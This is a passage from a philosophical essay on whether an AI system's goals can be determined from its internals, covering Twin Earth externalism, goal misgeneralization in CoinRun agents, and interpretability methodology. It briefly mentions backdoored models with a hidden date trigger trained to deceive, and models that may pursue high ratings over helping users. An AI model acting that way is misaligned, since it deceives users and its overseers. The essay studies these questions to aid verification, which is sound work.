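A third difficulty is that naturalness can mislead researchers who use it to predict what a model will do. In Lewis's theory, naturalness only decides between interpretations that fit everything the model would do, which rules out interpreting the models with the hidden date trigger as simply aiming to write secure code. But a researcher who has not yet tried the trigger might choose that interpretation because it is more natural. She would be using naturalness to guess at untested behaviour, and that guess is likely to be wrong if the model was trained to deceive.

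### What each constraint removes

The constraints exclude different rivals, so it helps to consider them separately.

| Rival reading | Internal swaps | Link to the input, with charity | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the belief reversed | excluded | excluded | not excluded |
| belief and desire both reversed | not excluded | excluded | not excluded |
| belief and desire exchanged | not excluded | excluded | not excluded |
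| names of doors permuted | not excluded | not excluded | excluded, if we accept it |

Internal evidence narrows the admissible interpretations, though swaps alone remove only the first rival in the table. More importantly, it shows which variables exist and which of them respond to the input, and without this the principle of charity is hard to apply. A reading that can't be refuted only because it permutes names matters little for safety, since it predicts the same actions as the ordinary reading. The reversed reading matters much more because it gives the agent the opposite goal, and we need an assumption about belief to exclude it.

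That assumption was easy to apply in the corridor because the camera showed where the cake was. In a language model, a state that responds to the words "the user is in danger" may only reflect a story, as with the deception features. A researcher can't infer from the model's next action whether it wants to help until she has settled whether it believes that someone is really in danger.

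## Whether internals alone fix what a goal is about

Even if researchers agreed on a network's circuit and features, and knew which of its variables was a belief and which was a desire, they might still not know what the desire was about. Since the 1970s, many philosophers have argued that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. They call such content wide. Narrow content depends only on the thinker's internal state, so an exact duplicate of the thinker must share it.

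### Twin Earth and arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. The two liquids look and taste the same, and in 1750 nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell them apart. Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth have the same experiences and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O, and his duplicate's applies to XYZ. Putnam concluded that a speaker's psychological state doesn't determine what his words apply to.

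People are mostly water, so the two men can't be exact duplicates, but Putnam had other examples without this flaw. In one, Twin Earth's pans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", and only an expert could tell it from real aluminum.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a patient who knows a good deal about arthritis but wrongly thinks he has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same physical history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for other ailments, including the one in his thigh. Although nothing inside him differs, in this second case he has no beliefs about arthritis, and what he believes about his thigh may well be true.

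Putnam's argument was about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* describes how other philosophers extended it to beliefs and desires. If Oscar wants a glass of water, his duplicate wants a glass of XYZ. Their desires can still be inside their heads. Donald Davidson compared such states to sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Someone who examined only the skin might not be able to tell it from a burn caused by a lamp.

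### Two copies of one network

Imagine a network that reads messages about bank balances and orders transfers to keep account 7 above $1,000. A company connects one copy to a bank and another to a simulator that happens to send the same messages as the bank.

| | Copy A, connected to the bank | Copy B, connected to the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and circuit | same | same |
| Causal role of each variable | same | same |
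| What it would do on any input | same | same |
| What makes the "low balance" variable active | a customer's balance | a number in the simulator |
| What a transfer order does | moves money | changes that number |
| What the goal variable refers to | disputed | disputed |

The Twin Earth case doesn't clearly support the view that copy A's goal is about real money and copy B's is about simulated money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that if someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth, his thoughts would at first still be about H₂O, because he acquired them on Earth. The two copies also acquired their variables in the same place. If the company trained the network on real accounts, copy B may have a goal about real accounts and be wrong about its surroundings. If the training took place in the simulator, copy A may be moving real money in pursuit of a goal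 about simulated money.

Many philosophers think that if Oscar stayed on Twin Earth, his thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ. It is unclear whether this could happen to a network whose weights no longer change.

### Causes, history and role

According to the simplest theory of content, causal covariation, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. This theory supports the tempting answer about the two copies, but it has trouble explaining mistakes. If corrupted messages also activate the "low balance" variable, then the variable covaries with "a low balance or a corrupted message". If that were its content, activating on a corrupted message would not be a mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this Fodor's disjunction problem, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

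A state's history offers a way to understand how the state can be mistaken. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that selection or learning can give a state a function, which the state can then fail to perform. In Ruth Millikan's theory, the mechanism that produces a state needs the right history of selection. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that her theory also requires the rest of the system to use the state in the right way. In Fred Dretske's view, a state represents what it indicates if learning gave it control over behaviour because it indicates that thing.

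*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection, so these theories can apply to networks. The analogy is imperfect because mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights to lower the loss. On a selection theory, copies A and B have the same content because they share a training history.

A third approach is functional role theory, on which a state's content depends on how it interacts with inputs, other states and outputs. If we describe the inputs and outputs as messages, the copies have the same content, but if we describe them as bank balances and movements of money, the contents differ. So to use this theory, we first have to decide whether the network's role ends at the messages or includes the money.

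Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines a system's history with its relations to the world. A system first needs a task function, an outcome that it produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. That process can be natural selection, a contribution to the system's own survival, or learning from feedback. The system's internal states then get their content from correlations or structural similarities with the world that help explain how it achieves the outcome. Training with rewards is learning from feedback, so a network doesn't need an evolutionary past to have a task function. But Shea sets aside beliefs and desires as harder cases, so his theory might explain what a feature represents without explaining what the network wants.

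### The coin at the end of the level

These theories imply different answers about a network whose training never separated two possible goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied such networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in random reachable places.

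The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to pursue the wrong goal. The share of coins collected could easily hide this, since an agent can pick up the coin in passing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, the agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, while a baseline agent used to estimate how often that happens got it in 55.5%.

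Even "it wants to reach the end" is ambiguous, since the end of the level is both a wall and the furthest point to the right. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and helps train the actor, which chooses the actions. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the actor seemed to aim for the right and the critic seemed to value the wall, although the researchers had rewarded only the coin.

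The table applies each theory to the two copies and to the state that guides the coin agent.

| What fixes content | Copies A and B | The coin agent |
|---|---|---|
| causal covariation | different contents | coin and end equally in training, the end in test levels |
| selection history | same content | probably the coin |
| functional role, as signals | same content | a pattern of button presses |
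| functional role, as events in the world | different contents | moving right |
| Shea's combination | same content, unless later feedback separates them | the task is getting the coin, but the state may represent the way right |

The entry for selection history is "probably" because two descriptions fit the selected outcome. Touching the coin released the reward, which suggests that the state's function is to lead the agent to coins. But every rewarded run also ended at the far right, so its function could be to lead the agent there. Philosophers have the same difficulty with a toad that snaps at flies, since its visual state could represent flies or small, dark, moving things.

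The choice affects how we describe the failure. If the agent's goal is the coin, it goes past the coin because it is mistaken about where coins are, but if its goal is to move right, it makes no mistake. Langosco and colleagues prefer the second description because it fits what the agent does when the coin moves. A strict selection theorist might prefer the first.

We can turn the game into a Twin Earth case. Suppose one developer rewards an agent for touching the coin, and another gives an agent the reward at the same moment, but for reaching the end of the level. If they use the same levels and random seed, both agents get the same rewards at the same times, so training gives them identical weights. A selection theorist could hold that one agent has a goal about coins and the other has a goal about the ends of levels. We couldn't discover this difference from the weights, and we wouldn't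 need it to predict what the agents do, since they would behave identically in every new level.

Evidence about training can still help predict an agent's behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere at test time. A training record can therefore show whether the agent had a chance to learn the difference between two goals.

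If training included no cases that distinguished two possible goals, the training record doesn't show which one the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the training rewards hadn't favoured colour over shape.

### Do a language model's words refer?

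Language models can describe goals in words, and those words might refer to things in the world that the models have never encountered. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a student called Luke texts it to a friend after reading a single, mistaken sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The ants' pattern means nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Kurt Gödel.

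A speaker can refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's words can refer even if it has never seen or touched anything, provided it belongs to the community. They think it plausible that a model does belong, but leave the question open, partly because membership may require an intention to use words as others do.

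Other philosophers disagree about whether language models' words refer. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) also defends reference by appeal to outside factors, but according to Mandelkern and Linzen, it holds that the standard theories are too centred on humans to apply without changes. Gary Ostertag argues that language models lack the intentions needed to refer. Patrick Butlin accepts that chatbots refer, but not that language models in general do. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald deny that the models belong to our speech communities, but think their words refer anyway because the models are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible.

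A model may also belong to many communities at once, and Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could make its words' reference indeterminate. For example, if its training text came from both of Burge's communities, its word "arthritis" might have no definite meaning when applied to a thigh.

Even if a model's words refer, we can't conclude much about its goals. Mandelkern and Linzen address only whether the words refer, which they distinguish from whether the model itself does. If a model writes "I will protect your savings", the word "savings" could refer to the user's savings even if no internal variable does. Luke's case shows that a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it, so successful reference is weak evidence of what a model will do.

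### The case for narrow content

Fodor once argued that psychology needs narrow content because a thing's causal powers depend on its internal properties. An astronaut who lifts a weight on the Moon that you can't lift on Earth isn't necessarily stronger than you, since we would have to compare you both in the same place to find out. Likewise, if we swapped copies A and B, each would do what the other had done, so what they share seems to explain their behaviour.

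Burge replied that scientists often classify things by their normal surroundings. For example, a heart differs from an organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. Fodor later abandoned the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

For predicting a particular network, however, the argument for narrow content is strong. Let π be the network, x its input and E the environment, treated as a function from actions to outcomes. Then

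action a = π(x), and outcome y = E(a).

Wide content doesn't appear in either equation. The copies take the same action because π and x are the same, and their outcomes differ because E differs. If the action affects the next input, we can repeat the calculation at each step.

Philosophers have also imagined "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance. On a strict selection theory, Swampman has no thoughts about anything because he has no history. Suppose a disk error wrote the money-managing network's weights onto a blank drive. The copy's variables might lack content too, but if someone connected it to the bank, it would move the same money. Treating the copy as safe because it had no goals would be reckless.

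Stephen White and Fodor proposed defining narrow content as a rule that gives the wide content for each context. For the money-managing network, the rule might be that the goal is about bank balances if the messages came from a bank during training, and about numbers in a simulator if they came from a simulator. A common objection is that narrow content so defined isn't true or false until we specify a context. The objection matters less to someone checking a network, who can find out where it was trained and where it is running.

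Some philosophers reject wide content altogether. Tim Crane argues that Burge's patient has the same concept in both communities, since he is disposed to do the same things. Gabriel Segal points out that people have acted on beliefs about witches, although witches never existed. A network could likewise pursue something that existed only in its training environment, and we could explain its actions even if its goal referred to nothing in the real world.

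### What a verifier has to add

Someone verifying a system's goals doesn't have to settle the dispute about reference, but she needs more than the internals. In practice nobody can compute π for every input or describe E completely, so she has to decide which differences between rival goals to investigate. Pursuing the coin and pursuing the end of the level lead to different actions once the coin moves, so she can test for this difference or look for its causes inside the network. No experiment on Oscar's behaviour in 1750 could show whether his goal was about H₂O or XYZ, so she would need to know which planet he came from.

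The money-managing network raises both kinds of question. Does it aim for money in the account, or only for a message that reports a high balance? A tester could offer it a way to change the message without moving any money. She could safely run this test on copy B to learn what copy A would do, because both copies respond in the same way to the same inputs. This works only if the network can't distinguish the simulator's messages from the bank's.

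To learn whether the network could harm a customer, she also has to trace its connections and establish whose account it reads and what its transfer orders do. This evidence comes from the deployment and can't be found by studying the circuit.

The training record should show what triggered rewards and which possible goals always went together. For language models, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, from fine-tuning, which can use a separate reward model. With a reward model, helping the user and getting a high score may coincide throughout training, like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. If the record shows that they always did, someone needs to test the model on cases where they differ.

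If a network keeps learning after deployment, the verifier also needs to know what it will be rewarded for. The two developers' identical coin agents would begin to diverge if both kept training after the coin moved, because one would be rewarded for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the end.

Wide content does matter when she checks whether a system's statements are true. Suppose copy B reports that account 7 holds $900. That is correct for the simulated account, but the real account holds $5,000, so whether the report is true depends on which account it is about. Copy B would not be lying in either case, because it reports the balance its internal state represents.

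## Missing evidence or no fact of the matter

Several explanations of one network can pass the same tests, and this can happen for different reasons. One explanation may be true, but nobody has yet run the experiment that would show it. The explanations may state the same fact in different notations, as 0 °C and 32 °F do. Or they may conflict, and no fact makes any one of them true. Philosophers usually call the case of missing evidence "underdetermination" and the case with no fact of the matter "indeterminacy".

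To help tell these cases apart, we can ask whether further interventions, including ones nobody has tried, could rule out all but one of the rival explanations, and whether the rivals make different predictions in any possible case.

| Reading | Could further interventions leave one explanation? | Do the rivals predict different things in some case? |
|---|---|---|
| missing evidence | yes | yes |
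| two notations | no | no |
| no fact | no | yes |

The last row is possible if we allow explanations to be wrong some of the time. Otherwise it looks impossible, since any case in which the rivals differ seems to be a test between them.

### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) describes a tiny network in which more evidence settles the matter. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B. Either node alone is enough to make Y equal X.

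If we test a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass. The empty circuit fails because it outputs 0 when X is 1. If we prefer the smallest circuit that passes, we rule out the pair, but A and B still tie. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie.

Interventions on single nodes can rule out a proposed circuit. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. A circuit consisting of B alone gives A no role, so it predicts 0.

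| Proposed circuit | Ordinary inputs | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | right | right | wrong |
| B alone | right | wrong | right |
| A and B | right | right | right |
| neither | wrong when X = 1 | wrong | wrong |

Only the pair passes every test, so the earlier tie came from missing evidence. The preference for small circuits had favoured the two wrong answers. That mistake could matter in practice, because someone who tried to switch the behaviour off by removing A would find that Y still followed X. The three edges that Chen and colleagues removed from GPT-2 behaved similarly, since removing any one of them did almost no harm.

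If two explanations differ only by a change of coordinates, every intervention described in one has a counterpart in the other with the same output, so we can prove that no experiment will ever distinguish them. Without such a proof, failing to find an intervention that separates two explanations is weak evidence that none exists. Méloux and colleagues point out that they knew in advance which interventions would separate the explanations in their example. Finding such interventions in a large network, where a second pathway may operate only in some contexts, is an open problem.

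Adding tests can never enlarge the set of explanations that pass every test without error. But explanations of language models are rarely perfect, and researchers usually compare their average scores. Suppose explanation A is wrong on 10% of one kind of trial and 20% of a second kind, while explanation B is wrong on 20% of the first kind and 10% of the second. A scores better if researchers run only the first kind. If they run an equal mix, both explanations are wrong 15% of the time, so the extra evidence creates a tie.

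### Two patterns in the same behaviour

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, described how such a tie could be permanent. He held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. Listing a grid of 900 black and white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots mostly form black and white bars, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions, which count as noise, takes fewer bits. Two people might find different descriptions that are equally short, and then disagree about which dots are noise.

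Dennett imagined Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes differ, even about whether she will kill herself. Suppose, for example, that each man makes 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 84 and are right about 80 of those. They disagree on the other 16 and each is right about 8, so both are 88% accurate. If Brown's eight correct predictions in the disputed cases had something in common, Jones could use it to improve his account. Otherwise, each man can treat his own misses as noise. Dennett concluded that, in that case, no deeper fact would make one account the true description of Ella's mind.

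Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Dennett thought this comparison made the disagreement look too harmless, since switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change any predictions.

Dennett accepted that a close enough look at Ella's brain would show what she was about to do, but said that this replaces the interpretation of her mind with a prediction from physical details. It wouldn't show that Brown was right about the rest of her beliefs. Researchers can easily look this closely at a network, and they can also search its activations for something that predicts when each account will succeed. The search is worth doing because apparent noise can have a pattern. For example, three distances helped to predict when the maze-solving network would ignore the cheese. Claiming that there is no fact about a network's goal means claiming that no such pattern remains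 to be found, which is hard to establish.

Another of Dennett's examples fits the table less neatly. Two people agree on everything a machine will do but think it is running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett held that the question of which program it is really running has no answer. By the two tests above, the two descriptions differ only in notation, because their predictions are the same. But they differ in more than notation if "error" has a use beyond prediction, such as in deciding what to repair. The same applies to "wants" in the case of the cake-lover and the cake-hater.

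### Is translation different from physics?

Quine thought theories in physics might be underdetermined, but translation was indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains the difference. Two complete theories of the world might both fit every possible observation. This is trivial when one theory only spells a word differently or is the German version of the other. Quine left open whether there could be rival theories that no translation would reconcile. He changed his mind several times about whether to call both rivals true, but he never thought the existence of such a rival would cast doubt on our own theory.

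Quine held that a description of someone's mind, such as that she has a certain belief, states a fact only if something physical depends on whether it is true. Most statements about belief meet this condition, because a person's nervous system differs according to what she believes. Some may not, and Quine's example was belief in the essential nobility of man, which can be hard to tell from lip service.

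Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that a linguist is in the same position as a physicist. Every theory goes beyond its evidence, he argued, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that the choice between translations would remain open even if every truth of physics were settled.

The dispute between Quine and Chomsky is unusually concrete for networks, because researchers have access to nearly all the physical facts. They know every weight and can record or change any activation. If two accounts agree on all these facts and on the effect of every possible intervention, Quine would say that nothing inside the network makes one account true rather than the other. A defender of Chomsky could answer that there are still facts about what the network computes, and that we should look for them as physicists do, by asking which account is simpler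 or explains more networks.

Two things limit how often Quine's conclusion applies. First, the relevant physical facts include the network's training and surroundings, as with the money-managing network. Second, researchers can have all the weights without knowing everything that follows from them. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts, so there will always be cases that nobody has computed. Much of the disagreement about language models could therefore come from missing evidence, even when all the weights are available.

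Quine also came to regard the strong form of his thesis, that whole sentences could have conflicting but equally correct translations, as a conjecture. He thought it trivial to prove that the parts of a sentence could refer to different things without changing what the whole sentence conveys, as in the example of the permuted doors. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees, in a sense, and that the degree is probably not very high.

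### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that generalises well contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the ur-explanation, which researchers can extract. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the ur-explanation if its values at each layer closely match the network's activations, so getting the right output isn't enough.

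This standard rules out one of the wrong circuits even without a new intervention. When X is 1, the circuit consisting of A alone has B at 0, but in the intact network B is 1. However, the false explanation "Y copies A, and B does nothing" gives the right values for A, B and Y on both inputs, so matching activations can't rule it out. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require evidence from interventions, and this example shows that such evidence is necessary.

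Their main argument adapts a well-known one for scientific realism, the view that our best scientific theories are approximately true. Relativity makes accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theory were badly wrong. Networks also predict new data well, so they have probably captured some of the world's structure. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, it has probably captured some of the network's structure.

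This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation is at least partly right, but a much weaker reason to think that only one explanation is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but if two rivals predict every layer equally well, the argument supports both. They accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on her concepts and on what she wants to do with it. One mechanism can have many good descriptions at different levels of detail, so this is compatible with their realism as long as the descriptions don't conflict.

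On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to be useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours a version of this in which an explanation e is a simplified stand-in for the network. The researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation she will consider and a measure of error. She then looks for the explanation with the lowest

L(e) = average error of e's answers over the chosen questions.

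If the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as 1, L(e) is 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy. She is free to choose the questions, but the network then determines which explanation has the lowest L(e) and whether there is a tie.

Usefulness can't replace evidence, since the circuit consisting of A alone is useful for predicting Y but not for disabling it. Méloux and colleagues point out that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true explanation. So realists and those who judge explanations by their usefulness need many of the same experiments, although they disagree about what it would mean if no evidence could ever decide between the explanations.

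### Assumptions that papers don't state

When researchers say that a circuit or feature causes a behaviour, they usually rely on assumptions that their tests don't check. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines how often researchers admit this in their papers. One person read ten papers, chosen to cover circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing.

| What the audit looked for | Result in ten papers |
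|---|---|
| a section on the assumptions behind the causal claim | none |
| partial discussion of those assumptions | 6 |
| a test that could show an assumption to be false | none, though 3 had partial checks |
| a good score presented as if it established the cause | 5 fully, 3 partly |

The two papers that clearly separated scores from causes were both mainly about how the methods fail.

In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions, and judged that 19 to 26 of them used a score in place of an argument, depending on how one resolves their disagreements. This audit is weaker evidence than the first, which drew on the main text. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract has no room for a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (κ = 0.26).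 But Lin and Liu acknowledge that the first audit's ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is.

They propose that papers making causal claims should

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal,
2. name the strategy that supports it,
3. list the assumptions and the evidence for each,
4. test each core assumption, show how much depends on it, or state what would count against it,
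5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Their example is the circuit for indirect object identification. Identifying it requires assuming that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that swapping activations doesn't activate a parallel pathway, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour.

Researchers can, in principle, test the first two of these assumptions. Removing A and B separately and together would reveal the second pathway in the small network. But a model with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so in practice researchers can test only some combinations. The assumption about the score gap is partly a choice, because it depends on what researchers want to explain.

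Comparisons with random networks test another common assumption, that a result reflects something the model has learned. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis showed brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on BERT, and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

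This kind of test can show that a result is worthless, but it gives no reason to prefer one good result over another. For example, a circuit of A alone and a circuit of B alone might both beat every random network.

Other assumptions can make an explanation unique without any evidence. If a researcher considers only a set of circuits that excludes B, only A remains. Restricting alignment maps to rotations and assuming that beliefs normally fit their causes are more reasonable choices, but they also rule out rival explanations without evidence against them. When nobody can test an assumption, a researcher can still report which other explanations would pass without it.

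### Which disagreements about goals affect conduct?

Some disputes about what a system wants are disputes about what it will do, while others involve no disagreement about its behavior as long as the network stays the same.

| Rival accounts | A case in which predicted actions differ | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| it wants the coin, or the end of the level | the coin is somewhere else | missing evidence |
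| it wants money in the account, or a message reporting a high balance | it can change the message without moving money | missing evidence |
| it wants cake and sees correctly, or avoids cake and is always wrong about where it is | none | two notations, or a question for the principle of charity |
| it represents cake behind door B, or a door that comes just after one with cake behind it | none | two notations, for predicting actions |
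| it wants one thing with lapses, or another with different lapses | wherever the lapses differ | missing evidence, or no fact if no pattern exists |

The first two disputes deserve the most effort, because an experiment can settle them and a mistake could have serious consequences. A developer who can't tell whether a model wants to help users or to get high ratings shouldn't call the dispute philosophical until she has tested cases where the two conflict.

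In the cake example, the two accounts predict the same behaviour only if we keep each belief with its matching desire. Someone who learns only that the agent "avoids cake", and assumes that it can see where the cake is, will expect it to walk the wrong way. The two accounts can also lead engineers to make different changes if they want to correct the agent's false beliefs. The agent has no false beliefs on the ordinary account, so they would leave it alone. On the reversed account, they would flip the unit that tracks the cake, and the agent would then walk away from cake instead of towards it. Both accounts correctly predict this result, but only the reversed account gives the engineers a reason to make the change.

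If two accounts of a goal are like Brown's and Jones's, it may be pointless to keep asking which is right, but the cases where their predictions differ still matter. Suppose that "it wants to help" and "it wants high ratings" predict a model's behaviour equally well, and that when helping and ratings conflict, the model chooses each about half the time, with no pattern anyone can find. There may be no answer to which of the two it really wants. Its operator still knows that its help is unreliable in those cases and can have a person check its work there.
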